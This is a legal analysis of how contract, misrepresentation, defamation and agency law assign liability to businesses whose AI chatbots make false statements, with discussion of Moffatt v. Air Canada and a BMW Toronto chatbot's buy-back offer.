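# Who is liable when a business's AI agent makes false statements to third parties

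## The legal routes from a false statement to a liable business

When a business's AI agent makes a false statement to the public and someone suffers a loss as a result, courts may have to decide who pays. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that talks or acts for a business; a customer-service chatbot is the simplest kind. Most of the law that courts apply is much older than the software. It comes from contract, misrepresentation, defamation and consumer protection, and from agency law, which governs when one person's words and acts bind another. The rules in England, the United States and Canada are broadly similar but differ in detail, while German and Chinese courts start from statutory codes.

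In a hypothetical case, a furniture shop sells a sofa in its clearance sale for $600. The policy page on its website correctly states that clearance sales are final. A buyer who is unsure whether the sofa will fit asks the AI agent in the shop's chat window whether she could return it. The agent replies that she has 30 days to return it for a full refund, so she orders it. The sofa does not fit, and 25 days after delivery she asks for a refund. (British and EU consumers have a 14-day right to cancel most online purchases, but it has expired by then.) The shop points to its policy page and refuses.

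The buyer bears that loss unless a claim succeeds. She is the *third party*, which here means anyone outside the business who receives a false statement or is the subject of one. The shop is the *deployer*, the business that put the AI agent in front of customers. There may also be a *supplier*, the firm that built or configured the agent, and a *model developer*, the company that trained the underlying language model.

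She has a contract with the shop but normally none with the other two companies, so they are hard to hold liable. Her loss is pure economic loss, meaning she lost money without injury to a person or damage to property, and courts are reluctant to award damages for this in negligence. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* explains that in English law such a claim generally depends on a "special relationship" in which one side has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. A company whose name she never saw is unlikely to have assumed that responsibility.

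The fullest English treatment of these questions is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026. The taskforce is an industry-led body chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* (2026), a notice from the chambers of one of the drafters. The statement is not law, though judges have adopted earlier ones. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) reports that, on the taskforce's analysis, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, and a business cannot escape responsibility merely because a chatbot produced the false information.

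### Why the answer can be wrong when the policy page is right

A shop normally connects the language model to its own documents. Software searches them for relevant passages and gives these to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer by predicting the likely next words, one fragment at a time. The passages make the policy's wording more likely to appear, but this basic procedure doesn't check the finished answer against the policy. Many shops take returns within 30 days, and the model's training text often says so, which makes "within 30 days" a likely answer even for a shop that has made an exception. The search can also find the general returns policy but miss the line about clearance goods.

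Such a statement, fluent but unsupported by the sources, is usually called a hallucination. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) attribute hallucinations to how the models work rather than to bad inputs. A model's predictions tend to be accurate on subjects that appear often in its training data, but on obscure subjects its output is a statistical best guess. ChatGPT 3.5, for example, produced the false statement that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, when he had only written articles about them. One shop's clearance exception is similarly obscure. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, but their false answers still read just like true ones, so the buyer can't tell them apart.

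Testing an AI agent before launch gives only limited assurance that it will answer correctly afterwards. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe a known instability in such systems, which can give different answers when the same question is repeated or paraphrased. A shop that tests a question about returns and gets the right answer therefore can't be sure that the next buyer will get it too. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that a conventional program has a finite list of possible responses, even if it is too long to test in practice, whereas a language model can produce any sentence. They also point out that simple keyword chatbots give wrong answers, so the legal problem did not begin with language models.

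### What the buyer would have to prove

Her most direct argument is that the shop made her a promise and broke it. She must show that there was a contract, which requires an offer, an acceptance, something given in exchange and an intention to be bound, and that the 30-day return right was one of its terms. Courts judge this by what a reasonable person in her position would have understood. The shop will reply that the terms she accepted at the checkout made the sale final, or that the chat answer described a policy without promising anything. She does not need to prove that anyone was careless. If she wins, the remedy puts her where she would have been had the shop kept its promise, so she returns the sofa and gets $600 back. The taskforce gives no guidance on whether a chat answer becomes part of a contract. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the taskforce's draft left contract formation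 out of scope.

Misrepresentation covers false statements of fact that lead someone to enter a contract or do something else that harms them. "You can return this within 30 days" qualifies if one reads it as a description of the shop's policy. The claim has three grades, depending on the state of mind behind the statement.

To be liable for fraudulent misrepresentation, or deceit, the maker of the statement must have known it was false or been reckless about its truth. The claimant must also have relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Damages are generous, and American juries can sometimes add punitive damages.

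Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the business failed to take reasonable care and that the buyer lost money by reasonably relying on its statement. A warning under the chat window that answers may be wrong mainly affects whether her reliance was reasonable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* observes that in English law the claim can rest on statute or on the common law, which requires assumed responsibility and reasonable reliance. The statute, the Misrepresentation Act 1967, is more favourable to the customer. Once she proves that the other party's false statement led her into the contract, that party must pay damages unless it shows that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, up to the time of the contract. That defence seems hard for the sofa shop to use, because its managers knew that clearance sales were final.

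She may still recover little in damages for misrepresentation. These damages are meant to put her where she would have been without the false statement, and a common starting point is the difference between what she paid and the value of what she got. If the sofa was worth the $600 she paid, that difference is zero, and she could only try to recover the costs of transport and resale.

A misrepresentation is innocent if the business had reasonable grounds to believe what it stated. The main remedy is then rescission, which undoes the contract, so the buyer returns the sofa and the business refunds her money. If she acts promptly and the sofa is still in a state to return, she gets exactly what she wanted, even though innocent misrepresentation sounds like the weakest claim.

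Defamation protects the person or business that a false statement is about. Suppose the AI agent had also said that the rival shop across the road sells stolen furniture. The rival could sue even though it never used the chat window or relied on the statement. It would have to show that the statement identified it, would damage its reputation and reached at least one other person. English law also requires serious harm, which for a trading company means serious financial loss, but ordinarily does not require proof of fault. In the United States, a private claimant must generally prove at least negligence, and a public official or public figure must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

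Consumer protection law works mostly through regulators. A misleading commercial practice is business conduct likely to deceive consumers and affect their decisions, and it is usually unlawful even without proof of intent or loss. No individual buyer of a $600 sofa has to bring the case, and the regulator can examine every answer the AI agent gave about returns. Where statutes also let consumers sue, the consumers often have to prove loss, and sometimes reliance.

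| Route | Fault | Reliance | Loss | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Not required | Not required | Required for more than nominal damages | Money that puts the buyer where the promise would have put her |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Knowledge of falsity, or recklessness | Required | Required for damages | Damages; rescission |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Lack of reasonable care; under the English statute the business must disprove it | Required | Required for damages | Damages for the loss that the statement caused; often rescission |
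| Innocent misrepresentation | Not required | Required | Not required for rescission | Rescission |
| Defamation | Usually none in England; at least negligence in most American cases | Not required | Serious harm in England; varies in the United States | Damages; sometimes an injunction |
| Consumer protection, by a regulator | Usually none | Likely effect on consumers is enough | Not required | Orders, penalties, sometimes refunds |

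### How agency law would handle a human clerk

Each of these claims fails unless the chatbot's answer counts as the shop's own statement or conduct, a step called *attribution*. When a person speaks for a business, agency law supplies the rules for attribution.

American courts often take those rules from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law by a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. It has no legal force until a court adopts it. Under § 1.01, agency is a relationship of trust in which a *principal* agrees that an *agent* will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. Suppose a human clerk had typed the answer about the sofa after the manager had told him never to accept clearance returns.

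The clerk had no actual authority to promise a refund. Under § 2.01, an agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants him to do, based on what the principal has communicated to him. This includes steps that nobody spelled out, but not steps the principal has expressly prohibited. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach a distant office by nine the next morning probably has implied authority to pay $150 for a courier, even though a slower-sounding service costs $75.

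He may well have had *apparent authority*, though, which is enough to bind the shop. Section 2.03 requires that a third party reasonably believe the actor has authority, and that this belief be "traceable to the principal's manifestations". Because of the second condition, an actor cannot create his own authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, likewise states that apparent agency never arises solely from the acts of the alleged agent.

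Two American cases show how much a business must do before outsiders can reasonably believe that someone has authority to commit it. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement, discusses both in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with an e-mail address at Recovery Express's domain bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The court held that the address alone gave the seller no reasonable ground to think he could commit the company. The judge remarked that otherwise even the night watchman could sign the president's contracts. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company put an agent in charge of hiring singers for recitals and secretly limited the terms he could offer. The limit did not protect the company, because the singers could reasonably infer from his job that he had ordinary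 hiring powers. On DeMott's reading, the question is what outsiders could infer about the agent's role from the principal's conduct. A clerk whom a shop has assigned to answer customers' questions about purchases looks much more like Edison's agent than like the man with the Recovery Express e-mail address.

*Ratification* is approval of an act after the event. If the manager reads the transcript and writes to the buyer that the shop will honour the 30 days, the law treats the clerk's act as authorised from the start. DeMott's *Ratification* describes this as a unilateral expression of assent to be bound by an earlier unauthorised act. However, the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* reports that, in a case about unsolicited advertising texts, the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not ratify the act of someone who was neither its agent nor purporting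 to be one.

The remaining doctrine is *vicarious liability*, which is liability for another's wrong without fault of one's own. Under § 7.07, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence or deceit) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. Under § 7.08, a principal is also liable for a tort when the agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal it. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), part of an open-access casebook, gives the example of an owner who tells customers that a friend will help sell a bicycle. The friend lies about what the bicycle is made of, and the owner is liable for the fraud.

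State courts have not all applied apparent authority to torts. The Connecticut Supreme Court did so in *Cefaratti v. Aranow* (2016), where a patient alleged that a surgeon she had assumed was the hospital's employee had left a sponge in her abdomen. The court drew on a 1905 contract case that put the loss on whoever had justified the mistaken belief. In *Authority, Vicarious Liability and Misrepresentation*, Tan (2012) argues that vicarious liability for false statements should extend exactly as far as the agent's authority. On that view, a shop would be liable for a sales clerk's false remark about the returns policy but not for a gardener's.

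### When the clerk is software

An AI agent cannot be an agent in law because it is not a legal person. Section 1.04 of the Restatement limits "persons" to individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. Under comment e on that section, as quoted in Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent", and "at present" programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell reads "at present" as leaving room for change and argues that systems able to handle unforeseen situations should count as persons. Desai and Riedl oppose this proposal because software with legal personality could shield its owner from liability. Air Canada tried a similar defence for its chatbot and failed.

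DeMott compares the program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, the user bears the consequences under agency law, even if neither the designer nor the user foresaw the malfunction. She rejects the comparison with an employee on a "frolic" of his own, whose employer is not liable for wrongs he commits outside his job. American legislation on electronic contracts takes the same approach, and the official commentary on the model state statute calls an "electronic agent" the tool of the person who uses it.

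A court can therefore hold the shop liable in two ways. It can treat the AI agent as if it were the shop's legal agent and apply the rules on authority by analogy, or it can treat the AI agent as the shop's tool and its answer as the shop's own words, much like a wrong price on a printed label.

The two views probably lead to the same result for the sofa. If the software is treated like an agent, the buyer can rely on its answers because the shop placed it under its own name where customers ask about purchases, and she reasonably believed that the answers stated the shop's terms. If the software is treated as a tool, no question of authority arises, and it is no defence that someone configured it never to offer refunds on clearance goods. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) calls the risk that an AI agent will exceed its user's wishes the "errant tool problem". Under either view,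 the shop need not honour an absurd offer. If the software had offered the sofa for one dollar, the buyer could not reasonably have believed that it had the authority to do so or, on the tool view, that the offer was serious.

The two approaches lead to different results in tort. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the defendant, and software cannot commit one because it owes no duties. The analogy with a clerk therefore supports a contract claim much better than a claim for negligent misstatement. If the AI agent is treated as a tool, the claimant must show that people were careless. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), following the taskforce, locates that carelessness in how they designed, tested and deployed the system. American agency law similarly makes a principal liable for its own negligence, which Gabison and Xian apply to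 a business that chose its AI agent without due diligence or failed to supervise it. The claimant also has one fewer party to recover from. A clerk is personally liable for his own torts, and the Connecticut Supreme Court counted it a merit of vicarious liability that the victim can recover from two funds. An AI agent has no money, so any second payer has to be the supplier or the developer.

English law on attribution is less settled than the Restatement might suggest. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* reports the taskforce's view that no English authority decides whether an AI system can speak "on behalf" of a legal person. The taskforce's statement gives two ways an output might still be attributed to a business. The business may have held its chatbot out as speaking for it, or it may have adopted the particular output as its own. The position is simpler when a human employee passes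 on the AI agent's answer. If a clerk copies the answer into an e-mail without checking it, the employer can be vicariously liable for the clerk's negligence. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin's *New tech, old law part 2* (2026) includes this situation in its account of the final statement.

### Whose knowledge makes a fraud

Fraud is the hardest claim to apply to software. In *Derry v Peek* (1889) the House of Lords confined deceit to statements that the maker knows to be false, does not believe, or makes recklessly, without caring whether they are true. Carelessness is not enough, and American law is broadly similar. At the sofa shop, the manager knew that clearance sales were final but did not know what the chat window was displaying, and nobody else in the business knew both. The software that produced the statement has no beliefs that a court recognises.

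In *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), the English Court of Appeal refused to find fraud by combining one person's knowledge with another's statement. The owner of a bungalow knew it had trouble with subsidence, but the estate agents who praised it to the buyers did not, and the court held that neither man had been dishonest. A court might likewise refuse to combine the manager's knowledge with the software's statement. Treating the AI agent as a tool slightly strengthens the buyer's argument, because the statement is then the shop's own, and the shop knew its own policy. But dishonesty also requires that someone knew the shop was making the statement, or did not care whether it was.

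According to Freshfields, the taskforce similarly concludes that deceit requires the developer or user of the system to have intended the false output or been reckless about it. Some academics would avoid this requirement by attributing intentions to the program itself. Desai and Riedl cite a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, under which courts would presume that an AI program meant to bring about any result that could reasonably be foreseen from what it did. Desai and Riedl object that such language leads readers to credit software with human capacities, and note that Ayres and Balkin accept that programs have no intentions.

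Fraud then depends on what people at the business knew and when they knew it. A manager who configures the AI agent to promise refunds that the shop will not pay commits ordinary fraud, but one who launches it in good faith does not commit fraud when the first buyer receives a wrong answer. Suppose forty buyers then complain about the same answer, the complaints reach the manager, and the shop does not correct the agent. The forty-first buyer can argue that the shop no longer believed what its agent was telling people, or no longer cared whether it was true, and she can use the shop's complaint files and chat logs as evidence. The first buyer has no such evidence but little need of it, since neither a contract claim nor rescission for innocent misrepresentation depends on what anyone at the shop knew.

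## Air Canada's chatbot and the bereavement fare

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false answer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision whose facts closely resemble the sofa example. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded a passenger $650.88 in damages because the airline's chatbot had described its refund policy wrongly. The tribunal has a mandate to resolve disputes quickly, cheaply and informally. It hears small claims of up to $5,000, as the law firm Lerners notes in its comment on the case.

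Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate on a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page about the policy. According to that page, the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete.

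Moffatt bought a ticket for the next day at $794.98. Moffatt, whom the decision calls "they", also phoned the airline on 11 November and heard that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that anyone on the call discussed claiming the fare afterwards. On 16 November they bought a return ticket for $845.38, and on the 17th, the day before flying home, they applied for the discount. Months of e-mails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The representative also pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. They never agreed on a refund.

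Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed $880, and an employee represented Air Canada. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Rescission, which suits the sofa buyer well, would have been little use to Moffatt, who had already taken both flights.

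### How Moffatt met the five elements

Rivers took the test from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that they reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

Rivers took one sentence to find that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because the airline was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. Jasper Wong, writing in the English bar's magazine *Counsel*, points out that Rivers cited no authority for this. The result is still hardly surprising, because Moffatt was buying a ticket on the airline's website after asking its chatbot about the price. That is a far closer relationship than any customer has with the company that built the chatbot.

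Showing that the statement was false also took little argument. The chatbot's answer contradicted the linked page, and the airline had already conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading.

Air Canada denied responsibility for the statement, arguing without explanation that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In his view the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a static page or in a chat window. He did not mention agency law, but his result matches the view that software is the tool of the business that uses it.

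The separate-entity argument is Rivers's paraphrase, though news reports often present it as Air Canada's own. The airline's actual argument was, if anything, broader, since it also covered human staff, and employers are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers. The barrister Matthew Hoyle made a similar point in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hoyle, 2024), a message to an e-mail list for private-law scholars. He wrote that even if the chatbot were a separate person, the airline had given it apparent authority to answer customers' questions by placing it on the website.

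The finding of negligence is the least explained part of the decision. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, because the airline had not explained why the "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Both reasons concern what a customer could be expected to do, rather than what Air Canada did or failed to do when it wrote, tested or updated the chatbot. The airline gave no evidence about that. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets how little the decision reveals about why the airline was negligent. Lerners comments that, without any explanation of how the chatbot worked, the tribunal "easily landed on a finding of negligence".

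### Reasonable reliance when the right answer is one click away

Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the website. Rivers rejected it because Moffatt had no reason to know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not. On this reasoning, a business that publishes two conflicting answers can't blame the customer for believing the wrong one.

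The argument was somewhat stronger than his summary of it suggests, because the chatbot's answer linked to the correct page. A company could reasonably hope that a customer about to spend $795 would follow a link to the full policy. But the answer looked complete without the link. It covered people who had already travelled, set a deadline and named the form to fill in, so a reader would expect the linked page to add detail rather than contradict the answer. Moffatt was also booking a flight for the next day, hours after a death in the family.

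The decision does not record whether Moffatt opened the page. Lerners writes that Moffatt did not. Rivers's reasoning did not require him to settle the point, but it could matter in another case, because a reasonable person who had read both statements would know that one must be wrong and would ask the airline which one before paying.

The telephone call might have mattered more than the web page. If the representative had told Moffatt to arrange the discount before flying, it would have been hard for Moffatt to justify still relying on the chatbot. If Moffatt had mentioned the 90 days and the representative had not corrected this, the claim would have been even stronger. Air Canada was more likely than Moffatt to have a record of the call, but it produced none.

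Rivers also treated the two tickets alike, although Moffatt bought the second one five days after the chat and had more time to check. In such a case, a court could reduce the damages for the customer's own carelessness. Enyo Law reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks this partial defence is available in principle for harm caused by AI, but is less likely to succeed against a private person than against a business. Nothing in the decision suggests that Air Canada asked for a reduction.

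The remaining issue was Moffatt's loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full fare. He thought Moffatt's conduct was consistent with this, because they had asked about bereavement fares before booking and had diligently pursued the refund afterwards.

### The arithmetic of the award

Moffatt subtracted two fares of $380 from the total paid and arrived at $880.36. Rivers accepted $380 as the base fare for each flight, but found that bereavement tickets, like the original ones, would also have included airport and security charges and sales tax. He therefore replaced the original fare of $695 or $681 on each ticket with $380, kept the fixed charges and reduced the tax accordingly.

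His calculation contains two $10 errors. The ticket prices he recorded add up to $1,640.36, but he used $1,630.36. He also recorded the outbound bereavement fare as $474.23, but its parts ($380, $62.12 and $22.11) add up to $464.23. Without these errors, his method would have given Moffatt $20 more.

| | Outbound | Return | Correct total | Tribunal's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 | $1,630.36 |
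| Price with a $380 fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 | $979.48 |
| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 | $650.88 |

Rivers added $36.14 in interest, running from Moffatt's first refund request, and $125 in tribunal fees to the $650.88. The total was $812.02, payable within 14 days. Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it, and the airline could not show otherwise.

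Citing an earlier British Columbia case, Rivers used the common measure of damages, the price paid minus the market value at the time of sale, and treated the $380 bereavement fare as the market value. That is an odd use of the term, because the fare was discounted for a particular group of customers, and a seat on a next-day flight from Vancouver to Toronto was presumably worth about what other passengers were paying. Under the ordinary meaning of market value, Moffatt's damages might have been close to zero, like the sofa buyer's.

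The same figure has a better justification. A correct answer from the chatbot would have told Moffatt to request the discount before travelling. They were already on the telephone to the airline that day, so they would probably have requested it then and flown for $380 plus charges and tax. The false answer deprived them of that chance. Rivers did not give this justification, and his finding that Moffatt would not have flown at full fare does not establish what they would have done instead.

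Air Canada could have disputed the $380, but it denied all of Moffatt's allegations in general terms and offered no evidence of the real fare. Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, meaning he assumed the airline had withheld the evidence because it would not have helped its case.

### What a prepared defence could have argued

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the published document that sets its fares and conditions of carriage, but it only described the terms and did not submit them. Rivers held that a "sophisticated litigant" should know to provide the terms themselves, and that the airline had not proved a contractual defence.

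Kelvin Low, a law professor on the same e-mail list as Hoyle, asked what the terms were and whether they would be enforceable against a consumer. Low (2024) guessed that they included an "entire agreement" clause, which confines the contract to its written terms. The decision does not identify the terms, but Air Canada's *Domestic Tariff* (2024) contains two likely candidates. The airline issued this version two months after the ruling, but the two rules date from June 2018 and June 2020, so they were very probably in force when Moffatt booked.

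Under Rule 110 of its tariff, Air Canada must sell bereavement tickets before travel, and the customer must supply proof of the death before the airline issues the ticket. This rule would have helped the airline more than its web page, which barred requests "after travel has been completed". Moffatt applied on 17 November, before the flight home, so the web page's ban arguably did not apply to the return ticket. The tariff's requirement of proof before ticketing would have ruled out the bereavement fare for both tickets.

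Rule 5(J) provides that no "agent, servant or representative" of the airline has authority to alter or waive its terms. Rivers's summary of the argument he found remarkable uses the same three nouns. It seems quite possible that the employee was trying to invoke this clause and that Rivers, without its text in front of him, took the argument for a claim that the airline was never liable for what its agents tell people. Properly presented, the clause would at least have been a recognisable defence to a contract claim, since a customer who knows that an agent cannot change the terms cannot rely on the agent's apparent authority to do so. It is a weaker answer to negligent misrepresentation, because Moffatt complained that the chatbot had misdescribed the terms, which requires no authority to change them. Few customers would know of the clause anyway, since the document containing it is 94 pages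 long.

Air Canada had another possible argument, which does not appear in the decision. Section 67(3) of the *Canada Transportation Act* (1996) prohibits a domestic airline from applying any fare or condition of carriage that is not in its published tariff. Air Canada could have argued that this section prohibited the refund the chatbot had described, and that awarding Moffatt the same money would circumvent the ban. This argument might well have defeated a contract claim. Moffatt could have answered it in negligence by saying that damages compensate for a loss and are not a fare, and that a legal ban on retroactive discounts gave the airline more reason not to advertise one.

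On negligence, Sookman suggests that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer, though wrong, was not careless. The airline would have had to show who wrote the answer, whether anyone had compared it with the policy, and whether earlier customers had complained. That evidence could easily have hurt its case. A CTV News comparison of Canadian airlines' bereavement fares described an Air Canada policy that allowed refunds after travel on international flights if the customer applied within 90 days of the death. The chatbot's answer gave 90 days from the date the ticket was issued, but it may still have been left over from an older policy. If so, an employee who read it alongside the current page would have caught the mistake.

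Sookman adds that the airline did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability for wrong answers. In *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, published in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, he asks whether a customer can reasonably rely on an AI system while knowing that such systems can be unreliable. Nobody put that question to Rivers. The question is serious for chatbots that display a warning with every answer, but a business that invites customers to ask about its prices and policies has a weak argument that they should have ignored the replies. Wong makes a related argument that it would be odd for a general disclaimer to reduce to nothing the duty of a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee.

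The defence may have been poor because Air Canada had no lawyer to present it. Daly (2024), a Canadian law professor, told the list that parties before this tribunal generally may not use lawyers, and that it was unclear whether the airline's employee had any legal training. He was replying to Barry Allan of the University of Otago, who had wondered whether Air Canada was borrowing from defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for automated search results. That would have been a poor analogy, because a search engine mostly displays other people's statements, while the chatbot was describing Air Canada's policy on the airline's own website.

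### What the ruling supports

No court has to follow *Moffatt*. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion on the list, called it a low-level decision in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed", but he expected it to be the first of many similar cases (Hedley, 2024).

The scholars on the list largely accepted the result. Low wrote that the passage on the airline's responsibility for its website "must be correct", whether the technology behind a statement is "deterministic or stochastic" (stochastic meaning that chance plays a part in its output). Hoyle saw no difference between a chatbot that gives incorrect answers and an FAQ page that displays incorrect information because of a software error. According to Slaughter and May, the UK taskforce similarly thinks that, under English law, a court would probably treat statements by a chatbot on a business's website as made by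 or for the business.

*Moffatt* was probably not a case about generative AI, though many commentators took it for one. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot most likely selected from answers that people had written in advance. If so, it was not built on a language model, and its mistake was not a hallucination. After learning this, Sookman concluded that the decision confirms long-standing law on programmed computers but does not show how the law will treat AI-powered chatbots.

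That seems too pessimistic about attribution. The older cases Sookman cites rest on the idea that a computer does what its programmers told it to do. In 1972, for example, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer operates only on the information and directions its programmers give it. That reasoning fits a language model badly, because nobody wrote or chose the sentence it produces. Rivers relied instead on the chatbot being part of the airline's website. A business that connects a language model to its website also makes it part of the site, so this part of his reasoning applies easily.

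His finding on reasonable care carries over less well to language models. A business can check every answer in a script against its policy before launch, but it can only test a sample of a language model's answers. A business that had tested its AI agent thoroughly, given it the current policy and monitored its conversations could plausibly argue that one wrong answer in many thousands was not negligent. *Moffatt* gives no guidance on how much testing would be enough, because Air Canada offered no evidence that it had done any.

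The decision has influenced commentary more than courts. The *UBC Law Review* published a comment on it, *Lying Chatbot Makes Airline Liable* (St-Hilaire, 2025), and Wong describes the decision as apparently the only authority directly on whether a chatbot's provider owes a duty of care for negligent misstatements. The commentary mentions no later ruling that follows or distinguishes it, although small tribunals issue many decisions that nobody writes about. Wong thinks the cost of litigation helps to explain the lack of authority, since a person misled by ChatGPT would rarely find it worth suing OpenAI. Moffatt could pursue an $880 claim because the tribunal charged $125 in fees and did not require a lawyer.

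## Car dealers and online shops whose chatbots made offers

Jake Moffatt won damages because a chatbot had misdescribed an airline's existing policy. When a chatbot offers a price or discount, the customer usually wants the deal honoured, so a court would have to decide whether the seller made one. The best-documented dispute over such an offer arose in 2026 at BMW Toronto, a car dealership whose chatbot offered a customer about C$7,000 more for his car than the dealer meant to pay. The dealer withdrew the offer but restored it after CBC News contacted the dealership, and no court ruled on the dispute.

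### How a loan balance became a price

Zack Giacomelli, a funeral director, bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership in 2023. By 2026 it needed expensive repairs, and while it was in the dealer's workshop he asked online whether the dealer would buy it back. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" soon texted him. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Quinn confirmed how much he still owed on his car loan and offered him that amount, C$27,162.79. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* quotes a text saying the deal would leave "no money owing, and no cash back".

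Giacomelli was happy with this but asked for more to see what would happen. He requested $28,500 according to Jalopnik, or $28,000 according to The Autopian. Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, and added, "Let's lock in today at 3:30." Moments later a sales consultant phoned to revoke the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot that had made an error and that the dealer would pay only about $20,000. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* adds that nothing in the chat had identified Quinn as AI.

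The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that the dealer had never programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts, only to relay offers that staff had worked out. Because of an employee's miscommunication, the software had treated the loan balance as the dealer's price. After CBC contacted the dealer, the dealer reinstated the $27,162.79 offer and Giacomelli accepted immediately. Shadbolt also promised that only human employees would present such offers in future and that customers would know when they were dealing with AI.

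Every account of the episode goes back to CBC's report, but that report is well supported. Giacomelli shared his texts, and the dealership's manager confirmed the offer and explained the error. Despite its title, Edelstein's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (2026) describes a dealer that gave way to a journalist's enquiry, with no judge involved.

### Whether Giacomelli had a contract

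A proposal is an offer if its maker appears ready to be bound by it as soon as the other side accepts. Quinn's first price looks like an offer because it was for a particular car already in the dealer's workshop, stated the amount to the cent and dealt with the loan.

It does not matter that no human at the dealership knew the message had gone out. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about automated cryptocurrency trades, draws on two English decisions on this point. In a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. In 2007 the High Court held insurers to policies that a broker's software had generated automatically, although the insurers did not yet know the policies existed. Both businesses had set up their machines to make contracts. A chatbot that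 a shop installs to answer questions about opening hours has a different purpose, but by Shadbolt's own account, relaying offers was part of Quinn's job.

Giacomelli probably ended the original offer by naming a higher price. In *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), an English court held that a buyer who answers an offer to sell for £1,000 with a bid of £950 has rejected the offer and cannot later accept it. Common-law courts, including Canadian ones, still follow that rule. However, if Giacomelli was only asking whether the dealer might go higher, the offer stayed open, because an enquiry does not reject an offer.

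He could argue instead that Quinn accepted the higher figure. Edelstein reports that a lawyer consulted by CBC thought it was reasonable to believe there was an agreement, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". The opposite reading seems at least as natural, since "the team" still had to consider the figure and a meeting to lock in a price suggests that it isn't locked in yet. A judge who found an agreement would also have to decide whether the price was $27,162.79 or the higher sum. A business can normally withdraw an offer for any reason until someone accepts it, so BMW Toronto might well have won in court.

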